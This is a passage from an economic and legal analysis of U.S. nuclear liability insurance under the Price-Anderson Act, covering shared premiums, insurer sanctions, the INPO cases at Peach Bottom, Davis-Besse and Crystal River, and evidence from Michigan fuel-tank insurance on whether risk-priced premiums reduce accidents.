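Sharing liability weakens each owner's incentive to buy safety equipment. Suppose a spare emergency generator costs $100,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of that accident at one plant by 1 in 10,000. The owners as a group would save an expected $450,000 a year in retrospective premiums, so it would be worth buying collectively. But an owner with one reactor would save only about $4,700 a year, and an owner with 20 would save about $95,000, still slightly less than the generator costs. If retrospective premiums were the only consideration, neither owner would buy it.

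The other owners have good reason to want the generator installed, but each of them also has only a small stake. Each saves about $4,700 per reactor, which would hardly pay for one engineer's visit, and each would prefer that somebody else paid for it. Under this layer, an owner with one reactor has the same stake in its own plant as in any other owner's reactor.

Owners can solve this by splitting the cost the way they split the loss. If every owner paid k/N of the $100,000, each reactor would be charged about $1,050 and save about $4,700. The fractions cancel, so every owner, whether of one reactor or 20, gains from any measure that saves the group more than it costs. Shared liability therefore gives owners a reason to fund a common inspectorate, as ANI's refund plan does. But it gives the inspectorate no power over an owner that ignores its advice, because ignoring it doesn't change that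 owner's share of the bill.

The Act should not be credited with producing INPO. When the operators founded it in 1979, the most they could owe per reactor for someone else's accident was $5 million, and liability payments for Three Mile Island, the accident that frightened them, never came close to reaching the shared layer. The clean-up of the plant itself was far more expensive. Arceneaux and colleagues put it at about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The shared layer adds only a weak incentive to the strong reason owners already have to avoid wrecking their own reactors.

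### What the shared layer costs in an ordinary year

Because owners pay only after an accident, the layer costs them very little in most years. Its expected cost depends on how likely a very large accident is. If every reactor has the same small chance p of an accident that exhausts the layer, then:

expected cost per reactor = 95 × p × $165.9 million

If p is one in a million per year, that comes to about $16,000. The last column of the table shows how much of it comes from the owner's own reactor, the only part the owner can reduce by taking more care there.

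| Yearly chance per reactor | Expected yearly cost per reactor | Part due to the owner's own reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1,600 | $17 |
| 1 in a million | $16,000 | $166 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $158,000 | $1,660 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 million | $16,600 |

It is hard to say which row is right. Arceneaux and colleagues give a probability of 0.05 over ten years for accidents that damage a reactor's core. They must mean the whole American fleet, since at that rate for each reactor the country would have a damaged core about every two years. Spread over 94 reactors, that is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. Most such accidents would cause far less than $16 billion of harm to the public, as Three Mile Island did. If one in ten exhausted the layer, the expected cost would be about $84,000 per reactor a year, and if one in a hundred did, about $8,400. Accidents that used up only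 part of the layer would raise both figures.

The last column matters more for safety. An owner that let its reactor become ten times as dangerous, going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, would add about $1,500 a year to its own expected bill. That is trivial compared with the average liability premium of $1.1 million, which does vary with ANI's view of the site. The other owners' combined expected bill would rise by $140,000 a year, and nothing in the Act lets them charge this to the owner responsible.

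### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Free-market critics object more to the Act's limit on liability than to the sharing of it. Bradley (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, a paper for the American Institute for Economic Research, argues that the limit moved the risk of a major accident from the industry to taxpayers and victims. In his view, federal regulators then had to decide how safe reactors should be, because owners and insurers, who would normally decide, no longer had enough money at stake. He wants Congress to repeal the Act and leave both safety and insurance to private firms. If he is right, the Act has weakened a market that might have regulated safety in place of the NRC.

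Capping an insurer's liability weakens the price signal for safety. Suppose one plant has a 1 in a million chance each year of a $56.8 billion accident and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. An insurer liable for the full amount would need to charge the second plant about $511,000 a year more to cover the difference in expected losses. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million would need to charge only $4,500 more. Both prices are accurate for the cover sold, but an extra $4,500 a year gives the owner almost no reason to make the plant safer.

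Estimates of the subsidy's size depend on the method. Bradley cites an estimate that the original limit was one-fourteenth of the potential cost of an accident, which appears to come from dividing the government's $500 million by the $7 billion of property damage in the worst case of the official 1957 study. Today's limit is about two-sevenths of the highest estimate in the operators' risk assessments. These ratios show how much of a catastrophe's cost would go unpaid, but they don't account for its probability, so they can't show what the limit is worth to an owner in a normal year. The Congressional Research Service reports the dispute but gives no yearly figure for the subsidy.

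A simple estimate of the yearly subsidy per reactor is the damage above the limit times the yearly chance of the accident. Damage from the $56.8 billion accident would exceed the limit by $40.5 billion. The subsidy is then about $40,000 a year if the chance is 1 in a million, $405,000 if it is 1 in 100,000, and $4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, even $4 million a year is only about 50 cents per megawatt-hour, or less than 2% of the average generating cost of an operator with one plant.

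This estimate could be too low. An accident on the scale of Fukushima would cause more than $180 billion in damage above the limit, and insurers charge much more than the expected loss for a risk they don't understand, as the nuclear pools did in the 1950s. The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that without the limit the owner would have paid the $40.5 billion. Most owners could not pay that much, and a company gains nothing from being excused a debt it would have escaped through bankruptcy.

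That last point is also the main reply to the critics, since unlimited liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If an owner with one reactor, $5 billion of assets and a $500 million policy caused the $56.8 billion accident, then under unlimited liability without sharing, the owner would lose everything and the victims would get at most $5.5 billion. Under the Act they would get $16.3 billion, and perhaps more from Congress. Supporters of the Act are right that it serves victims better in a case like this, and the money is more certain and probably comes sooner.

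The reply is weaker on deterrence. The same owner could lose $5 billion under unlimited liability but only $166 million under the Act's shared layer, so the threat of bankruptcy would be a much stronger deterrent.

Most of that difference comes from the sharing rather than the limit. If Congress abolished the limit but kept the equal shares, the owner would owe about $593 million, still far less than $5 billion. A critic who wants owners to bear the cost of their own carelessness should therefore worry at least as much about the owner's share, k/N, as about the $16.3 billion limit. The Act doesn't make the owner at fault pay a larger share, but Congress could require this, up to what that owner could afford, and still keep the pooled money for victims.

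What operators can afford limits any reform. Arceneaux and colleagues examined some operators' accounts and concluded that the most they could afford was between $20 million and $50 million a year. The present maximum annual payment of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range. At that rate, an owner would need 24 years to pay $593 million.

It is unclear whether private insurers would sell more cover if the liability limit were removed. The Act already requires operators to buy as much as insurers will offer on reasonable terms, but the amount has not grown in real terms. In 2019 dollars, it was $518 million in 1960 and $469 million in 2017, although insurers paid out very little in between. Defenders of the Act can argue that about $500 million is all the market can bear, while critics can argue that insurers had no reason to find more money while the law protected their customers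 from larger claims.

Power companies and equipment makers have told Congress repeatedly since 1957 that without some limit on liability they would probably leave the industry. They had an interest in saying so, but they may well have meant it. By 1955 five utilities had announced plans for nuclear plants and none had acted on them. Bradley accepts that the limit got reactors built, but thinks construction should have waited until there were fewer designs and insurers knew more about the risks. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the country should have had nuclear power before anyone could insure it properly, which a better estimate of the subsidy wouldn't settle.

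Congress is unlikely to return to the question soon, because in 2024 it extended the Act by 40 years, to 31 December 2065. Reactors licensed by then will keep their protection for as long as they operate. In 2021 the NRC had recommended an extension of ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because new reactor designs were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

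## Loss of cover, refused claims and other pressures on nuclear operators

A surcharge costs a reactor operator the value of a few hours of output a year, and the shared layer costs it very little until some operator has an enormous accident. If insurance disciplines operators, it probably does so through the harsher threats of refusing to pay for damage after an accident or no longer insuring the plant. INPO, the NRC and lenders can also press an operator without any insurer's help, so it is easy to credit insurers with their effects.

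| Sanction | Who imposes it | When the operator feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher premium | ANI or NEIL | Every year until the insurer is satisfied |
| Refused claim | ANI or NEIL | Only after damage has happened |
| Loss of cover | ANI or NEIL, backed by the NRC | Within days or months, even without an accident |
| Pressure outside insurance | INPO, the NRC, lenders, other chief executives, the operator's own board | At any time |

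A refused claim can cost an operator hundreds of millions of dollars, but managers who don't expect an accident won't worry much about who would pay for one. Loss of cover could ruin an operator even if its plant has never had an accident, so it is potentially the strongest sanction an insurer has.

### How a cancelled policy could close a reactor

Unlike a shop that loses its fire insurance, a reactor operator can't carry on without cover, because federal rules make insurance, or something equivalent, a condition of running a reactor. *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (eCFR) requires $500 million of primary liability cover for any large reactor, as well as participation in the shared layer. If the NRC finds an operator's protection inadequate, it may suspend or revoke the licence. A separate rule, described in the Federal Register (2016), requires on-site cover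 of $1.06 billion or whatever smaller amount insurers generally offer. The NRC raised the on-site requirement in August 1987.

Much of the pressure created by an insurer's refusal therefore comes from the state. The 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier example would lose about $315 million in revenue if it stood idle for a year, more than 1,400 times the $220,000 surcharge. Even if its operator saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing cover for a year, the expected loss would be $315,000, still more than the surcharge.

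Utilities' agreements with their bondholders also normally require them to insure their plants as similar utilities do, according to Baker & McKenzie's *Mandatory Property Insurance For Decontamination of Nuclear Reactors* (1982), a letter to the NRC from the lawyers for Nuclear Mutual. A utility that lost its cover could therefore break those agreements even if the NRC did nothing.

Under the model policy in the federal rules, a liability insurer's representative who finds an "unduly dangerous" condition may ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator refuses, the insurers may suspend its cover by notifying the operator and the regulator. The suspension begins at midnight on the regulator's next business day. The insurers may also cancel the policy on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

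NEIL has similar powers over property cover. The South Texas policy that Hyde sent to the NRC let NEIL cancel at any time on 60 days' notice if its board approved. NEIL could also suspend cover without notice if the NRC suspended the plant's licence or ordered a reactor to shut down. NEIL would then be adding to a penalty the NRC had already imposed. The operator would still owe retrospective premiums for other members' accidents while its own plant was uninsured.

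An operator that lost its policy wouldn't automatically have to close. Under the liability rules, the NRC "may" act but isn't required to, and an operator can show that it could pay from its own resources, although it needs the NRC's written approval to switch from insurance. For plants licensed under the newest rules, eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident* requires "reasonable steps" to obtain on-site cover, or proof of equivalent protection.

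A company without either kind of insurance would need about $1.56 billion available to spend on an accident, plus its share of any retrospective premiums. A few very large utilities might manage that, but the owner of a single reactor probably couldn't. The NRC would decide how much the insurer's refusal mattered in either case, so the sanction isn't entirely private.

### A threat that insurers may never have used

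Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with real power over operators, as does Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. But neither source describes a case in which NEIL or ANI cancelled or suspended a plant's cover, or threatened to, because the plant was unsafe.

GPU, the owner of Three Mile Island, came close to losing cover for a different reason. One property policy covered both of its reactors on the site, and each claim reduced the money available for the rest of the year. Claims for the damaged reactor looked likely to use up the whole limit. Baker & McKenzie put that limit at $300 million, while Marsh's later account gives $200 million. GPU asked the pool of ordinary insurers to restore the limit, but it couldn't.

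GPU then urgently needed to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid insolvency, but its banks were unlikely to lend while the undamaged reactor had no insurance. Nuclear Mutual agreed to insure the reactor and admitted the GPU companies as members, just in time for the financing to go through.

The episode shows how fast a gap in cover can threaten a utility, since lenders had doubts before any federal requirement for on-site insurance existed. The gap arose because the pool had run out of money to offer under the policy, not because anyone withdrew cover to punish GPU. The mutual rescued GPU even though the company had just had the industry's worst accident. This account comes from the mutual's own lawyers, who had a reason to make the rescue look important because they were arguing that the NRC should preserve competition between the two insurers.

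That competition may also have weakened discipline. In 1982, Nuclear Mutual insured 29 sites and the rival pool insured 34. The lawyers pointed out that any utility the mutual rejected as financially unsound could go to the pool. A utility rejected as unsafe might have done the same. Today it would have nowhere obvious to go. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes AM Best as saying that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the United States".

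NEIL's dominance makes cancellation more damaging, but it probably also makes NEIL more reluctant to cancel. A mutual's board answers to its members, and NEIL's board would be voting to put a member's licence at risk. The directors would want to be very sure that the plant was dangerous, and by then the NRC would probably be considering whether to shut it down.

NEIL has since written milder penalties into its contracts. A policy form of April 2014 in the NRC's files allows NEIL to adjust premiums and raise deductibles, separately from the old surcharge for the lowest INPO grade. These penalties fall under the part of the policy that, in 2006, dealt with inspections. An operator can ask for a variance, and it gets a proportionate refund when the adjustment ends. An insurer with such penalties has less need to threaten cancellation, and its threats are more credible to an operator that has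 already ignored several penalties.

The effect of threatening to withdraw cover is difficult to judge because nobody has been seen to carry out the threat. Operators may have kept their plants in good order partly because they feared losing cover. Or they may have given it no thought, because INPO or the NRC always dealt with a bad plant first. A third possibility is that NEIL made threats in private, which neither side would have wanted to publicize. The public record would be the same in all three cases. Letters between NEIL and the operators of badly run plants would help to show which explanation is right, especially letters from before the NRC stepped in.

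Some people in the industry treat the threat of losing cover as real. Jack Devanney, who argues for cheaper nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it "nearly impossible" to get insurance. Trout goes further and says that NEIL requires its members to join INPO, though the South Texas policy did not require this. Devanney also reports that the manager of a university research reactor worried far more about the insurer's inspectors than about the NRC's. This account is second-hand and concerns a small reactor outside INPO, but it suggests that operators can fear an insurer's inspectors, at least where no industry body does the same job.

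### Peach Bottom: warnings to the board

INPO's best-known victory over an operator came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Taylor and Wolak take their account of the case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO. INPO's first evaluation found that the plant's managers would not enforce proper standards and that head office was not supporting the changes the plant needed. A year later, inspectors found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met privately with him and his colleagues. The next evaluation still found many problems.

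INPO then set up an industry panel, which harshly criticized the company's senior management. Philadelphia Electric's board responded by pushing the top managers into "early retirement". Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

Trout, citing the same part of Rees's book, emphasizes instead that INPO took the unusual step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. The two accounts are compatible, because INPO couldn't dismiss anybody but the board could, and the directors could no longer say they didn't know about the problems.

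The NRC had already ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant could not reopen without the NRC's approval, and INPO was telling both the NRC and the company's directors that the managers were the problem. INPO's criticism might have carried much less weight if the reactors had still been earning money.

Neither account mentions an insurer. An insurer may also have written to the company, but the events can be explained without one. Taylor and Wolak add that INPO has several times pressed owners to shut a plant, delay a start-up or replace managers. An industry body can evidently impose serious consequences on operators without controlling their premiums, if its findings reach people with the power to act on them.

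### Davis-Besse: corrosion that inspections did not stop

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a much less flattering case. In March 2002, workers found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining of stainless steel still held back the pressure there. The first investigations concluded that the corrosion had gone on for years.

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders can't easily find out how it rated the plant beforehand. But either the inspectors from INPO and the insurer failed to find the corrosion, in which case the rating didn't reflect a serious risk, or somebody found signs of it and nobody imposed a sanction strong enough to make the operator act. Either failure weakens the claim that ratings and insurance kept the plant safe.

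The surcharge for the lowest INPO grade could not have helped, because no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. A larger penalty might not have helped much either. Davis-Besse stayed closed for about two years. At the price and output assumed earlier for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, a closure of that length would cost more than $600 million in lost revenue, before repairs, so the owner already had a strong financial reason to look after the reactor head. Its managers either didn't understand the danger or persuaded themselves that dealing with it could wait. A threat from NEIL would have changed their minds only if it had come with better information about the corrosion.

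The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later made a claim on NEIL. Policy wording can make such a claim very hard to win. The 2006 South Texas policy excluded "rust, erosion, or corrosion of any kind" unless a separate accident directly caused it. It also defined an accident as sudden, which ruled out any condition that develops over time. If Davis-Besse's policy had similar terms, FirstEnergy had to show that the damage happened quickly.

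Consultants working on the claim argued just that. Their account conflicted with the company's earlier statement to the NRC that the corrosion had been slow, and in 2007 the NRC demanded an explanation. The insurance claim had given the company a reason to defend a different history of the accident, even though the insurance system is supposed to help operators learn from mistakes.

An exclusion for corrosion should reduce moral hazard, because the owner pays for its own neglected maintenance. But it takes effect only when someone makes a claim, after the damage has occurred. Other operators may not learn much from the outcome, because under the South Texas policy, disputes that the two sides cannot settle go to binding arbitration rather than an open trial.

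### Crystal River: a claim too big to pay in full

In 2009, the owner of the Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida cut an opening in the concrete containment building to replace the steam generators, and the wall cracked internally. More cracks appeared during the repairs in 2011. There was no radiation accident. In early 2012, Insurance Insider's *US nuclear mutual in $1.9bn battle* (2012) reported that NEIL faced possibly the largest claim in its history. The timing and size of the claim suggest that it was for Crystal River.

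NEIL and the owner, by then part of Duke Energy, settled in 2013 for a total of $835 million. If the $1.9 billion in the headline was the full amount at stake, NEIL paid about 44% of it. Duke closed the plant permanently instead of attempting another repair.

The wording of the South Texas policy shows why a claim like this can be disputed. The policy excluded the cost of correcting faulty workmanship or design but covered damage from a separate accident that followed. Hundreds of millions of dollars could therefore depend on whether a wall that cracked while contractors were cutting it was an accident or the result of a bad plan. The policy limit applied to each accident, so the payout could also depend on whether cracks that appeared during repairs were a new accident or part of the first.

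NEIL's members have an interest in both sides of such a dispute, because each wants generous treatment if its own plant is damaged but also owns a share of the funds that pay other members' claims. NEIL tries to manage this conflict by describing the relationship as cooperative in its policies. Under the 2014 form, an operator can put its case to a panel, usually five employees of other member companies, which gives a non-binding written opinion. The panel could embarrass an operator with a weak case, much as INPO's meetings embarrass operators.

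NEIL did not charge its members a retrospective premium to fund the settlement. AM Best notes that NEIL has never used its right to charge one, so it must have paid from its reserves, reinsurance and other income. Members still bore part of the cost, since NEIL could otherwise have kept the money as surplus or returned some of it to them.

The unpaid part of the claim reflected a compromise over what the contract covered, not a safety penalty, and nothing about the settlement suggests that INPO's grade for the plant affected it. The payment must have influenced Duke's decision about whether to repair the plant, but by then the damage was several years old. The main lesson for other owners was probably to plan such work more carefully, and they would have learned that from the prospect of losing a reactor in any case.

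Once the reactor had closed for good, the requirement to buy so much insurance also weakened. In December 2015, Duke asked the NRC to let it cut its on-site cover from $1.06 billion to $50 million, according to the Federal Register, although the used fuel was still in a pool at the site.

### What made reactors safer after 1979?

Insurance was not decisive at Peach Bottom, did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, and paid for part of the damage at Crystal River. It could still have made the average plant safer, even if no single case shows this. The safety record of American plants improved after Three Mile Island, and Taylor and Wolak collect several measures of that record.

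The first is the capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. The national average rose from below 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so owners normally run them whenever they can, and a low capacity factor usually means that something has stopped the plant.

Taylor and Wolak also cite a statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell of how long reactors ran before an unplanned shutdown. The risk of a shutdown had been falling at each plant since it opened, but fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Finally, INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The index combines the capacity factor with measures such as the number of automatic emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of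 operation.

These figures measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a catastrophe. A reactor that breaks down less often is probably better maintained, but an owner can also raise its capacity factor by refuelling faster or by running it when it should be shut down. Davis-Besse could have scored well while acid was eating into its reactor head, as long as it kept generating. The large improvement at the worst plants should also be discounted somewhat, because a plant that had many shutdowns before 1979 partly through bad luck would tend to have fewer afterwards even if nobody had changed anything.

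Taylor and Wolak give four reasons for the improvement:

- more standard operating procedures, encouraged by INPO, the NRC and the industry's research institute
- the concentration of plants in the hands of fewer companies
- state schemes that paid owners more for higher output
- the introduction of wholesale electricity markets

Insurance isn't on the list. It also isn't among the five reasons that James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave for INPO's success, although one of those reasons was that operators must answer for carrying out its recommendations. The omissions don't prove that insurance had no effect, but people trying to explain the record apparently thought they could do so without it.

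Timing helps separate some of the causes. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, when ten utilities owned more than 70% of the country's nuclear capacity. This consolidation could explain much of the rise in INPO's index after 1995, because a company with many plants can spread good procedures among them. But it came too late to explain why unplanned shutdowns began to fall faster soon after 1979. Wholesale markets can't explain that either, nor can California's scheme for the Diablo Canyon plant, which began only in 1988 and rewarded every extra hour of output by fixing a price well above running costs.

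The effects of INPO and the NRC's post-accident reforms are much harder to separate, because both began at about the same time and affected every plant. Devanney thinks abolishing the NRC would not make plants any less safe, since INPO's inspectors are experienced operators who know what to look for. He also thinks much of the rise in capacity factors in the 1980s came from growing demand for electricity. If so, that rise is weaker evidence that anyone's inspections worked.

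Peach Bottom counts against his view of the NRC. INPO identified the problem, but the NRC closed the plant and controlled its reopening. Taylor and Wolak report that some observers think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and adopts INPO's standards. If so, the NRC and INPO are better understood as parts of one system than as rival explanations, and a test that credited only one of them would be misleading.

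The companies created that system because they feared another accident. Utilities have other ways to make electricity, so the public could decide to do without reactors, and several European countries turned against nuclear power after Fukushima. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms can expect to survive a crisis because the economy needs banks. But fear for the industry, like the shared layer, gives any one plant only a weak incentive, since a careless operator still benefits if everyone else is careful.

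Peer comparison puts pressure on individual operators. One chief executive told Rees that INPO's annual reading of the grades was "management by embarrassment". The leaders of the best-rated companies would "puff up and get a big smile on their face", and everyone in the room wanted to be graded 1. This explanation fits the finding that the worst plants improved most, which shared fear alone does not predict. Peer comparison also needs few resources, because it relies on the pride of a few dozen people who know one another.

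Embarrassment worked better when INPO shared its evaluation reports with fewer people. At first it sent them to the whole industry, hoping to shame bad performers. Chief executives worried about the consequences of harsh reports, and Rees found that inspectors had become so tactful that they held back criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis said discussions became more candid.

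Changes in the electricity market may now encourage owners to take more risks. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover an owner's reasonable costs, so owners gained little from taking risks. In a wholesale market, an owner can make a great deal of money by keeping a plant running when power is scarce. Taylor and Wolak note that prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant's running costs were around $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, enough to pay the $220,000 surcharge in less than five minutes. Deterring an owner from postponing a repair on such a day would take a much more serious consequence than a higher premium.

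Comparing plants insured by Nuclear Mutual with those insured by the pool in the early 1980s could show more about what insurance contributed. After heavy losses, each Nuclear Mutual member could owe up to 14 times its annual premium, while the pool's customers owed nothing beyond a fixed premium. A committee of senior engineers from member companies also advised the mutual on standards, and Baker & McKenzie credited the committee with improving plant reliability. If that is right, unplanned shutdowns should have fallen faster at the mutual's 29 sites than at the pool's 34. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups, so their influence would largely cancel out. A difference still might not be due to insurance, because utilities chose their own insurer, and those that trusted their engineers most may have been the most willing to join the mutual.

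## Whether insurers reduce accidents in other industries

Nuclear accidents are too rare, and too many different inspectors visit each plant, to show what insurers contribute to safety. Petrol stations, ships, law firms and police departments produce many more claims, and in one case a change in state law created conditions close to an experiment.

### What a premium does to a firm's choice of care

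Economists usually picture a firm choosing a level of care, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

total cost = c(x) + p(x) × L

Here c(x) is the yearly cost of care at level x, p(x) is the yearly chance of an accident at that level, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $10 million of harm to the neighbours, and the law makes the plant pay for all of it.

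| Level of care | Yearly cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Basic | $50,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| Good | $120,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Elaborate | $270,000 | 1.5% | $150,000 | $420,000 |

Without insurance, the firm chooses good care. Elaborate care would cost another $150,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $50,000.

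If an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat premium, the firm pays the same however careful it is, so it spends nothing on care. An insurer that expects this has to charge at least $500,000, and the firm pays $180,000 a year more than being careful would have cost. If the insurer can observe care and charges the expected loss at each level, the firm again faces the totals in the last column and chooses good care.

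The premium has to follow the firm's level of care fairly closely, though not perfectly. Moving from basic to good care costs $70,000 and reduces the expected loss by $100,000, so the premium must reflect at least 70% of the difference in risk to make the move worthwhile for the firm. If it reflects only half, the firm will stop at basic care.

A firm with only $2 million is judgment-proof, like the haulier described earlier. Its expected cost is $100,000 with no care, $110,000 with basic care and $160,000 with good care, so without insurance it takes none. Compulsory cover at an accurate premium would correct this, but the firm wouldn't choose to buy it, because its yearly cost would rise to $320,000. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about underground fuel tanks. Fines after a leak don't deter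 small owners who can go bankrupt, and owners also ignore safety mandates, but insurance can lead them to take the right amount of care.

The numbers also show why it is hard for insurance to improve on having no insurance. If a firm can pay for the accidents it causes, even a perfect premium only restores the care it would have taken uninsured. Insurance can do better only if something else was keeping care too low, such as a lack of assets or managers who underestimate the danger. If managers thought accidents were a tenth as likely as they are, they would expect basic care to save only $20,000 and wouldn't spend $50,000 on it. An insurer with better figures could correct that mistake through the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that competitive races and the hope of a government bailout can keep care too low.

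### Can insurers do a regulator's work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce accidents. Government inspectors see a small sample of what firms do, and nobody pays them by results. Courts see only the accidents that people sue over, and most of those cases settle. Insurers have large databases of past losses, which they use to set prices before accidents and to check claims after them. They can also refuse customers, coach them, write safety codes, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws.

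Ben-Shahar and Logue think competition pushes insurers to use these powers. In the example above, an insurer that required good care could sell the policy for $200,000. The customer would pay $320,000 in all, including the care, while a rival that required nothing would have to charge $500,000. The customer should therefore accept the first insurer's conditions. The Cato Institute published a shorter version of the argument, which is that insurers gain by requiring cheap safety measures. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's, and that some problems need government action.

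Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that it is mostly a mistake to call this prevention rather than damage control. In their view, an insurer has not prevented any losses if its deductibles and inspections only limit the moral hazard from its own policy.

They also think competition discourages insurers from preventing accidents. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market spends $2 million on research and discovers a valve that would cut the whole industry's claims by $5 million a year. Its own customers account for $500,000 of that. Its rivals can read its policy conditions, require the same valve without paying for the research, then cut prices until the saving goes to customers, so the first insurer may never earn its $2 million back. Customers can also resent inspections and advice, and a broker can usually find them an insurer that asks fewer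 questions. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged box-ticking that protects a firm in court without making it safer.

Part of the disagreement is that Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government regulators, whereas Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured firms with the same firms uninsured. Insurers could easily be better than an underfunded inspectorate and still leave firms no safer than they would be uninsured. Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed Ben-Shahar and Logue's article for Jotwell, thought that their claims still needed testing and that the answer would probably differ between kinds of insurance.

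Both sides expect mutuals and insurers that specialize in one industry to do more to reduce accidents. A specialist with most of the market keeps most of the benefit of its research, because few rivals can copy it. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so any savings it passes on in lower premiums go to its owners. Members also have a reason to accept inspections, since they pay for one another's carelessness. The American factory mutuals began in 1835, after a Rhode Island mill owner, Zachariah Allen, made his mill safer from fire and his insurer refused him a discount. He and other owners then formed their own company.

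*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* goes furthest, recommending a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, for the catastrophic risks of a few major AI developers. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it didn't fund the research. His proposal would solve the copying problem, but a monopoly would also remove the competition that, in Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, keeps insurers strict. NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, already lacks that competition.

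### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that premiums can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode underground, and leaking fuel can reach drinking water. In 1988 federal rules began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, either from an insurer or from a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition. The rest of the funds' money came from a fuel tax.

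By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared reported leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

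Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 1997 a station with three new fibreglass tanks could get cover for $825 to $1,350 a year. For three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer wanted $3,800, another wanted $5,610 and a third normally refused. A previous leak added 10 to 20% to one large insurer's premium. At that insurer's later prices, a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

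| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks from corrosion by the end of 1998. But Michigan's leak rate fell more than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites. Over eight years, that difference amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which saved about $400 million at $125,000 per clean-up.

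Yin and colleagues answer several obvious objections well. State funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used one while it existed, so careful owners couldn't have sorted themselves into private insurance. Michigan and Illinois also lost similar shares of their stations, with the proportion of sites still in use falling from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, but they risked federal penalties of $11,000 a day, and state rules required an inspection whenever a tank was removed.

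The estimate of 3,200 is probably too high, though, because Michigan started with the most leaks and so had the most room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56, and the change in insurance would account for about 2,000 fewer leaks. Michigan was also the only state that changed its system, so something else that happened there in 1995 could have contributed to the drop. The study's margins of error allow only for mistakes in the records, not for this possibility. Even so, the effect is large, and the prices are a plausible explanation for it.

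The study compares risk-rated insurance with flat-rate insurance. Michigan's change was like moving the chemical works from the flat premium to the accurate one. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept all the study's figures and still argue that private insurers only undid the moral hazard the state funds had created. The study can't settle this because no state left its stations uninsured, so there was no uninsured group to compare. But many stations were small businesses that couldn't have paid for a serious clean-up, so there is good reason to think they would have taken too little care without insurance.

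State fund officials also found it difficult to punish owners who broke the technical rules. They could in theory refuse to pay for a leak, but then nobody might clean up the fuel. One federal official told Yin and colleagues that paying for the clean-up came first. An insurer that covers harm to the public faces the same problem whenever refusing a claim would hurt the victims more than the policyholder, so it is easier to charge the policyholder more before an accident than to refuse the claim afterwards.

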